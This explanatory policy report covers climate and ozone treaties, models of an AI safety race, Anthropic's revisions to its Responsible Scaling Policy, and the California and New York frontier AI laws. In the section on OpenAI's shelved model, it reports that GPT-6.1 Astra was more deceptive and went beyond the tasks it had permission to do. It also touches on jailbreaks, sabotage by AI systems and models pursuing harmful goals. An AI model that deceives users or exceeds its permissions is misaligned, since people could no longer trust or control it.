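Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own pledge, which is not legally binding. The agreement has 195 signatories, as Harstad's model would predict. But despite these modest terms, President Trump announced in 2017 and again in 2025 that the United States would withdraw. Harstad warns that two climate agreements are too few to test a theory.

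### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 now requires countries to stop making and using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) almost entirely. These chemicals, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. According to the UN Environment Programme, all 198 possible members have joined, and the treaty has led countries to phase out 99 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

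Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could lose trade. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits, so a country could refuse to sign and still trade. A member that rejected a later, tighter limit counted as a non-member for the chemical concerned.

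In Barrett's example, any penalty for leaving above 12,600 would keep all ten countries in the ambitious treaty. Trade bans hurt outsiders more as membership grows, because each new member closes another market to them.

Richer members paid poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the treaty's fund has approved about $4.5 billion since 1991 for projects in 144 developing countries.

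The treaty also became strict in stages. In 1987 it required richer countries only to halve their CFC use by the late 1990s. Members later tightened this. Under the resulting schedule in UNEP's *Annex A*, richer countries had to freeze their use in 1989, cut it by 75 percent by 1994 and end it by 1996, with a few possible exemptions. Poorer countries had until 1999 to freeze theirs and until 2010 to end it.

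The treaty combined all these features, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Downs and colleagues also dispute that the treaty was deep. They cite studies suggesting that the early cuts were close to what countries were willing to make anyway, and note that most of the cuts came before ratification. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* attributes part of the contrast with Kyoto to how differently the United States judged its own interests in the two cases.

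This objection is strongest for the first cuts by rich countries and weaker for the later ban and for poorer countries, whose use of CFCs would probably have grown as they became richer. Montreal is good evidence that a total ban can get every country to join when substitutes are affordable and staying out is expensive. That would be harder to repeat for greenhouse gases, which come from almost every industry. Barrett warns that strong trade restrictions might not be credible or legitimate in a climate treaty, and recommends separate agreements for individual gases and industries.

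### Illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas used in insulating foam. Its concentration in the air should have fallen faster after the worldwide ban on CFC production took effect in 2010. But NOAA (2021), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, reports that the decline had slowed by 2013. Emissions rose from an average of about 56,000 tonnes a year between 2008 and 2012 to about 70,000.

Scientists detected the rise using 13 remote measuring sites around the world, and announced it in 2018. They then used wind data to trace plumes of polluted air back from two stations in East Asia. By 2019 they had linked at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to the area around two Chinese provinces, Shandong and Hebei, according to Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant's Mysterious Rise to East China*. Emissions of an ingredient of CFC-11 and of a gas usually made alongside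 it followed a similar pattern, which suggested new production.

The findings led the Chinese government to crack down on producers, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. Global CFC-11 emissions fell to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, and eastern China accounted for roughly 60 percent of the drop, though with a wide margin of error. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) conclude in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* that the world seems to have avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

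Nobody has located the source of the remaining emissions, because the measuring network has gaps. Countries have asked TEAP, the treaty's technical and economic panel, to consider pilot projects for better regional monitoring in its funding estimates for 2027 to 2029.

The firms that illegally produced CFC-11 evaded the ban, but China itself stayed in the treaty. The ban doesn't appear to have backfired, since the extra emissions were only about a quarter of the earlier level and lasted a few years. A milder limit might also have been harder to police. Any sign of new production is suspicious under a total ban, but if some production had been allowed, scientists measuring the air could not easily have distinguished illegal CFC-11 from the permitted amount.

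### A race between AI developers

A company that takes time to make its AI safe may lose to a competitor that doesn't. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this as a race for a large prize, such as dominating a market. In the simplest version, two developers each either always follow safety precautions or always ignore them. Precautions cost money and slow the work down, but a developer that ignores them risks a disaster that wipes out its earnings. Over time, developers tend to copy whoever has earned the most.

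Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, and the race is short enough that the prize matters far more than any income along the way. Two safe developers share a prize of 100, so each gets 50. Two unsafe developers also share the prize, but they finish sooner, so each share is worth 75. If an unsafe developer races a safe one, the unsafe one takes the whole prize, worth 150, and the safe one gets nothing. The figures for unsafe developers don't yet allow for disasters.

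| Risk of disaster | Each earns if both are safe | Each earns if both are unsafe | An unsafe developer earns against a safe one | Behaviour that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Unsafe |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Safe |

At a 50 percent risk, both developers would do better if both were safe, but each can gain by cutting corners. With these speeds, this dilemma exists when the risk is between about 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, safe behaviour spreads without any rule, and below it, developers cut corners and earn more as a result.

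*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds punishment, which slows down any developer that acts unsafely. If punishment is harsh and burdens the punisher little, developers become safe even when the risk is low. At a 20 percent risk, each then earns 50 instead of 60. Han and colleagues call this "over-regulation" because the burden of the precautions outweighs their benefit. It differs from backfire, because developers take more precautions than they would without the punishment.

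When punishment is less efficient, many developers still cut corners at the intermediate levels of risk where both would be better off working safely. A regulator could try to punish unsafe work only when the risk is high enough, but it would have to know the risk in advance, which is difficult with a new technology.

### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

Han and colleagues propose instead letting two developers decide before the race whether to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. If one then breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution slows the violator down. A developer that never commits can cut corners on safety without punishment.

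At the lower end of the dilemma range, the most successful developers offer to commit, work safely if their rival also commits, and punish a rival that cheats. If the rival refuses to commit, they cut corners, which removes the reward for refusing. At a 50 percent risk, a developer that refuses would earn 75 against a safe rival, but when both cut corners it earns only 37.5, less than the 50 it would have earned by committing.

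A developer could still earn 75 by committing and then cheating, so the sanction has to reduce that payoff to below 50. In the simulations, some cheaters survived when punishing a violator slowed the punisher as much as the violator. If the risk is low, developers can decline to commit and avoid precautions that aren't worth taking.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- Welfare means the developers' average earnings. At a 20 percent risk, cutting corners gains each developer 10. If it also did more than 10 of expected harm to the public, safety would be the better choice and the blanket punishment would be justified. The 2019 study found that its results hold when the competing developers share the damage from a disaster, but that still leaves out everyone else.
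- Developers have many chances to learn from one another's results. A catastrophe that ended the race would leave no such chance.
- Developers can see when a rival has broken its commitment, and can punish it.
- Developers that commit are willing to cut corners if a rival refuses. A company that cared about safety for its own sake might not be, and its rival could then gain by staying out.
- The race is short. In a long one, regular income matters more than the final prize, and safe behaviour spreads more easily.

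The assumption about welfare matters most for frontier AI, because people who never took part in the race could bear most of the harm. The model gives a good reason to make commitments conditional and to punish those who break them, but a much weaker reason not to regulate companies that refuse to commit.

### Making defection less attractive

A matching condition makes a commitment binding only if enough others accept it. Suppose Barrett's treaty takes effect only if all ten countries join. A country that refuses would then earn 3,800 instead of the 32,600 it would earn if the other nine went ahead, so it does better to join and earn 20,000. But it may doubt that the other nine would abandon the treaty, since they could earn 16,600 each by going ahead without it. A unilateral commitment, such as Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause, lacks even the protection of a matching condition.

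Members can also penalize countries and companies that stay out, as the Montreal Protocol's members did with trade bans. Such penalties might matter for AI, since the United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026. Members of an AI treaty might withhold advanced chips from countries that refuse to join. However, the members that make the chips would lose sales, and a large country might learn to produce its own.

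Verification matters because a country can gain even more by cheating secretly than by leaving. In Barrett's ten-country treaty, a country that left openly would earn 32,600, because the others would cut less in response. A country that stayed and secretly cut only 40 would earn 36,200 until the others noticed.

Harstad shows that better monitoring lets a treaty demand deeper cuts. Suppose a country earns 10 a year by complying, 16 a year by cheating until the others notice, and 4 a year after that. Over ten years, it earns more by cheating if the others take more than five years to notice. If a deeper treaty raises the earnings from complying to 12 and from undetected cheating to 24, the limit falls to four years, so the others have to notice sooner to deter cheating.

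CFC-11 emissions were relatively easy to detect because the gas spreads through the air, where scientists could measure it without entering a factory. Even so, about five years passed between the first slowdown in the gas's decline and the announcement of that slowdown. Skipped safety tests on an AI model leave no such trace. Satellite readings of a data centre's turbine emissions give some indication of its power use, but an inspector would need access to the company to find out how it tests its models.

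## What happened when Anthropic committed itself to requirements it came to think unachievable?

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research group GovAI. Anthropic never paused training under the promise and withdrew it in February 2026.

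### The 2023 policy

The policy covered catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic (2023) modelled it on the rules for biology laboratories, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous germs. The policy sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by what they could do.

| Level | Capabilities | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
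| ASL-1 | No plausible risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic thieves, and training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of copying itself and operating without human help | Security that hackers without state backing are unlikely to defeat, and tests in which experts fail to get seriously dangerous help |
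| ASL-4 and above | Left for later | Left for later |

Security matters because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without the company's safeguards.

Anthropic classified Claude 2, its latest model at the time, as ASL-2. It planned to test for ASL-3 abilities every three months, and whenever a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold. If a model came close to ASL-3 before the matching security was ready, Anthropic would stop training it. The company also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

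In the first version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It expected to loosen the policy only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

The second version, in October 2024, added a much broader escape clause. Williams and Freund explain that it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. Anthropic could also rewrite the whole policy with its board's approval, after consulting a separate body of trustees.

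In public, Anthropic emphasized its promise more than the ways out of it. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement responding to the British government, described the policy as one "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable aspect. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

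### Meeting ASL-3

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It could no longer make a good case that the risk from its newest model was low, though it had not shown that the model was dangerous. The main new protection was a set of classifiers, which are separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that it did this alone and at reasonable cost.

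Anthropic had also made the security standard easier to meet. In the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) records an amendment of 14 May 2025 that excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the company had to guard against. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. After finishing a round of tests three days late in 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It argued that rushing made the tests worse, which may well be true. But in both cases the company found a requirement awkward and changed it without needing anyone's permission.

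The next threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Once a model passed it, the company would have to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed the threshold, but that ruling out a pass was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than the company would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, and abolished the threshold two weeks later.

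### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
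| Protecting weights from hostile states | Expected of Anthropic at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for AI that does AI research | Replaces an entry-level researcher | Doubles the pace of AI progress |
| Plans for future safeguards | Higher levels, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of specific goals, which Anthropic may change |
| Public reporting | Separate reports on new models | Also a report every three to six months on the overall risk from all public models and some internal ones |

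Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks and added sabotage by AI systems. It kept an officer responsible for the policy and a channel for staff to report violations anonymously.

Anthropic kept some promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. If it has a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it but not necessarily a delay.

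After readers complained that the text seemed to rule out pausing in other cases, Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, goes slightly further by adding that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy doesn't require a pause.

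### Karnofsky's case for achievable targets

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had pushed for the change for about a year. In 2023 he had helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, develop the idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. On the day of the release he published a long account of what had gone right and wrong, stressing that the views were his own.

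Karnofsky's main example of success is the work on preventing jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers had to build classifiers, and engineers had to run them cheaply inside Anthropic's products. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partner companies used the same protection. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. They cooperated because the policy made the goal public and official. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without the policy, though he isn't sure the result justified so much effort.

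Security went less well. Staff disagreed about whether the ASL-3 standard required them to stop a skilled colleague with authorised access from stealing the model weights. Karnofsky considers that goal unrealistic in the time they had, and thinks the company would probably have met the weaker interpretation without some of its new measures. One of those measures limited how fast data could leave the company's network, which makes files as large as the weights harder to steal. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against many kinds of attack.

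The main problem was the levels above ASL-3, which staff generally understood to require protecting the weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the capabilities that triggered these requirements within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. The urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

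The old policy worked somewhat like the fixed penalties in economists' models of enforcement, because a company had to pause whether it had narrowly missed the standard or done nothing to meet it. Suppose a pause would cost the company 100. If work costing 10 gives it an 80 percent chance of avoiding the pause, the work is worth 80 and the company will do it. If a higher standard requires work costing 60 for only a 5 percent chance of success, the work is worth 5 and the company won't do it. The embarrassment of missing a public goal might be equivalent to losing only 20, but if work costing 10 gives an 80 percent chance of reaching the goal, the work is worth 16 and the company will do it. The comparison with fixed penalties is imperfect, because a company that had made some progress could expect a shorter pause.

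Karnofsky also thought the higher levels put pressure on Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have badly damaged the company, with little benefit to the public in his view. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, but he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

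More generally, he warned that people who find a safety requirement unreasonable may follow its wording while ignoring its purpose. Burdensome requirements that achieve little can also turn people against safety rules altogether, and take up the time of the employees who care most about safety. He proposes setting targets that are ambitious but achievable, much as a runner may finish faster by aiming for a personal best than for a world record.

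He also did not expect a pause to persuade others. Nine months after Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, and despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. He thought a company that stopped when it could no longer prove its models safe would look as though it was raising a false alarm.

### How far to trust this account

Karnofsky is one participant, and he campaigned for the change he describes. Anthropic gained from it, because the company may now keep training in situations where the old policy would have required it to stop. His admission about pressure is more believable because it is unflattering to the company, but it is also one of his main arguments for the change.

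He describes a temptation. Researchers could check Chinese power plants' reports of cleaner exhaust against satellite data, which did not fully confirm them. Outsiders have no equivalent way to check whether Anthropic judged its thresholds honestly. The timing of the February decisions looks awkward, since the company removed a threshold just as it was struggling to show that its model had not crossed it. But an Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, has said that staff were discussing a policy of this kind as early as January 2025, so the company did not come up with the change just to help that one model.

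The evidence that the higher levels were unachievable is also weaker than it appears. Anthropic quotes a report by the research organisation RAND that calls its top security level, SL5, "currently not possible", but the standard Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations was roughly SL4, one level lower. The quotation doesn't show that SL4 is out of reach for a company that wants to move fast, though it may be.

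Nobody knew in advance which targets were achievable. In 2023 Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to be difficult and to need substantial investment, and Karnofsky says only that the jailbreak goal turned out to be achievable. When his team wrote the new roadmap, it asked the people responsible for each goal whether they thought the goal was doable. That should prevent unachievable targets, but it may also exclude targets that people wrongly believe are impossible. Vinyl chloride manufacturers, for example, called a target impossible and then met it in 18 months.

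An early result illustrates the risk. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of its roadmap goals. One was to write an internal report on how changing its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. The other was to launch several "moonshot" security research projects, which is much easier than completing them. The company then replaced the second goal with more detailed ones.

### The critics

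Critics most often objected that Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitments. But he argues that people had relied on them, and that breaking them will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights from state-backed hackers. Mowshowitz also reproduces an exchange in which the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger rebuked a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Hubinger has since replied that he was arguing that the conditions were clear, and that he never said they could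 not change.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, argued that Anthropic had used the apparent firmness of its commitments to dismiss opponents, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment, and that many employees, including him, had described it as firmer than it was. He disputed the point about regulation because he saw the policy as a trial run for laws. Karnofsky said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

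Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to abandon it but should be held accountable for making the promise.

Karnofsky complained that people treated any loosening of the policy as dishonourable, which made mistakes hard to correct. Mowshowitz's most important objection was that this disapproval was what enforced the policy. A company that can weaken its policy without embarrassment has little to lose by doing so, and the new roadmap also relies on embarrassment.

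Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on openness but worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Criticism continued, and on 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The statement accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the abandoned promise to pause. In *AISN #86* (November 2026), the Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatures show how much trust Anthropic had lost, but many signatories had other complaints, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the revision.

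Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but warmed to it as they studied it. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will weaken their own policies without copying the new reports. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work, and they argue that it should campaign harder for regulation if it believes no company can act alone. They suggest promises it could easily have made regardless of competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for each safety goal.

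### Too demanding, or too easy to change?

Anthropic voluntarily adopted both the ASL-3 requirements and those for higher levels, and could revise either. It largely met the ASL-3 requirements and gave up on the higher-level ones, so how hard they were to meet clearly mattered. But how much meeting the higher-level requirements would hurt Anthropic depended partly on what its competitors did. A two-year pause would be far less damaging to a company whose rivals also had to stop.

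Anthropic's official explanation is that it faced a collective action problem, like the one in the model of a race between AI developers. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, disagrees, arguing that some companies close to the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. But every company in a collective action problem would welcome a rival's pause, so the disagreement depends on whether those companies would accept a joint one. If they would, a commitment that took effect once others signed up might have worked where Anthropic's failed. Otherwise, only a government could make them stop.

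How easily Anthropic could revise its requirements also mattered. American carmakers had to argue in public hearings for more time to meet the 1970 exhaust limits, but Anthropic needed only its own board's approval. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards and removed the obligation to go further.

Anthropic could instead have kept the old policy and used the escape clause when the time came. Karnofsky considered this and decided against it, partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow. Williams and Freund add that the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the danger posed by other developers' models, even if they added a lot.

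Anthropic was under pressure to misjudge its models' capabilities because the consequence was expensive and the company itself decided whether it applied. Version 3.0 dealt with the first cause. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that dealing with the second can work without relaxing any limit. Anthropic has taken some steps to address the second cause. It must now get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and the public version omits important information. Since April 2026, its trustees have also been able to request a review at any time, and they must approve the reviewers. But the company's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer still decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

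None of this shows that the old policy backfired. It led Anthropic to build safeguards it might not otherwise have built, and it helped inspire several laws and other companies' frameworks. A policy that stopped at ASL-3 might have achieved as much without a broken promise. But the threat of a pause may have driven the ASL-3 work. Karnofsky thinks most of the motivation came from having a public goal that the company's leaders supported. Version 3.0 will test this, because it keeps the public goals and removes most of the threat.

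### What other companies say about careless competitors

Other companies also reserved the right to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to lower its requirements if a competitor released a highly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind warned more loosely in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 that its adoption of the precautions might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

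OpenAI's conditions limit how far its standards can fall, but the limit depends on the least careful competitor's standards. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 10 and a careless rival's scored 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk might rule out such a drop, but OpenAI would judge that itself.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards and let the company weaken them if others did less, while the new one starts with weaker ones and adds more if others do more or if Anthropic is clearly ahead. Either design requires a company to know what its competitors are doing, which Karnofsky concedes is very hard, especially for models that a competitor uses only internally. Anthropic's promises to delay require "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, so they may rarely apply.

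### OpenAI's shelved model

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

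OpenAI accepted a delay during a close race, without any law or agreement forcing its competitors to wait. This is good evidence against the view that AI companies always abandon their own standards once those standards become burdensome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the companies, had said after Anthropic's revision that he could recall almost no exceptions to that pattern.

But OpenAI gave up much less than Anthropic had promised to. It withheld one model but kept developing others, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It also had a commercial reason to withhold the model, since customers would not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI judged a later model fit for release, so the standard was evidently achievable, and the episode fits Karnofsky's argument for achievable targets. It offers little evidence of what OpenAI would do if none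 of its new models could pass and its competitors kept releasing theirs.

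## How have AI companies responded to strict and light laws?

A company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did, but it has to fight, obey or find a way around a law it dislikes. California offers the closest comparison of how AI companies react to strict and light laws, because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote a bill of each kind. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the strict bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the light one, SB 53, exactly a year later.

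### California's two bills

SB 1047 covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill's main duties. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed strong cybersecurity and a way to shut the model down completely. It would then have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a catastrophe, and it could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk. Independent auditors would have checked the developer's compliance. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether customers meant to train a covered model.

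SB 53 replaced these duties with disclosure requirements. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. Developers must also report serious incidents and may not punish safety staff who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The law does not set a minimum level of safety for models.

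New York passed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which began as a strict bill and ended close to SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE, as first passed | RAISE, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers spending over $100 million on computing | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
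| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned | Banned | Not banned |
| Independent audits | Every year | None | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 became lighter as it moved through the legislature. To address opponents' concerns, lawmakers removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that without audits, catching a company that broke its safety promises would depend almost entirely on a whistleblower. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises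 from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that when Senator Wiener announced an earlier set of amendments, one of his messages ended with "No liability".

Companies reacted differently to the two bills. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that resistance to SB 1047 was widespread in Silicon Valley and included OpenAI. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. A year later, Anthropic formally supported SB 53. Its letter praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

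Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53, since it also said in the letter that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The bill resembled NHTSA's later car standards in that respect, but it could still prevent backsliding. Anthropic warned that without the law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

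SB 53 may also give companies a reason to promise less, because they can now be fined for breaking their own frameworks. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law probably had little effect on that decision, since the company gave other reasons and a fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

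### Why did Newsom veto one bill and sign the other?

Newsom's stated reasons only partly explain the difference. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller ones proved just as dangerous. Yet SB 53 uses the same computing-power threshold and applies its main duties only to companies with high revenue. He also objected that SB 1047 applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. SB 53 removed those standards, so stringency is the more plausible explanation.

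The sponsors of SB 1047 may have lost a year by asking for too much. If they had proposed a disclosure law in 2024, Newsom might have signed it then.

SB 1047 may instead have made the weaker SB 53 possible. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to study how to regulate frontier models, and SB 53 put many of their recommendations into law. SB 1047 also inspired the RAISE Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In a California State Senate press release on the day of the veto, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, said the bill had "inspired a national movement". His group had an interest in making that claim, but two states did pass frontier AI laws within about 15 months of the veto.

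SB 1047's history also shows that a small concession may achieve nothing. Wiener softened the bill six weeks before the veto. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* says that developers would only have to take "reasonable care", a standard from ordinary negligence law, and that a proposed new regulator was dropped. In an analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that its requirements were not onerous, partly because developers said they already did similar risk assessments. OpenAI and many other opponents still fought the bill.

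In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) argued that critics of SB 1047 and RAISE wanted a perfect law that nobody would ever offer them. He pointed out that both bills let companies choose their own safeguards. Critics objected to vague terms, state enforcers' limited resources and the burden on small firms, but almost any law has these problems. If Salib is right, making a bill milder won't satisfy such critics, though it may still satisfy a governor.

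We can't know what would have happened with a milder bill in 2024. The documented sequence from the veto to the expert group to SB 53 slightly favors the second reading, but the experts might have reached the same conclusions if Newsom had simply asked for a report. SB 1047 never became law, so its requirements could not have backfired. Demanding them delayed disclosure rules by at most about a year, assuming that California could have had those rules in 2024.

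### What New York cut from RAISE

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. An earlier amendment had already removed independent audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul replaced the bill's text with a near copy of California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). AI companies had been urging New York to follow California's model. Many technology trade groups had opposed SB 53 three months earlier, but by December it was the less demanding alternative.

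Hochul initially treated the rewrite as a best offer. Legislators then won back some of their provisions, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, even if they only reasonably believe one has happened. They must explain how they will "handle" risks, whereas California requires them to explain how they "approach" them. New York also created an office that oversees the law and can add reporting requirements. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) lists the fines in the agreed version, which were a tenth of the original amounts.

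The ban on unsafe releases was removed, and a threshold based on revenue replaced the one based on computing costs. A company can spend billions of dollars of investors' money on AI before it earns much revenue, so the new threshold could leave out a well-funded developer with a dangerous model. It could also leave out Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenue.

Assembly Member Alex Bores, a sponsor of RAISE, said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The sponsors began with a much stricter bill and ended with a law slightly stricter than California's, which suggests that their ambition helped. But they gave up the provisions that would have restricted what companies could release.

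RAISE provides no evidence yet about compliance. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments delayed enforcement until January 2027.

### The fight over preemption

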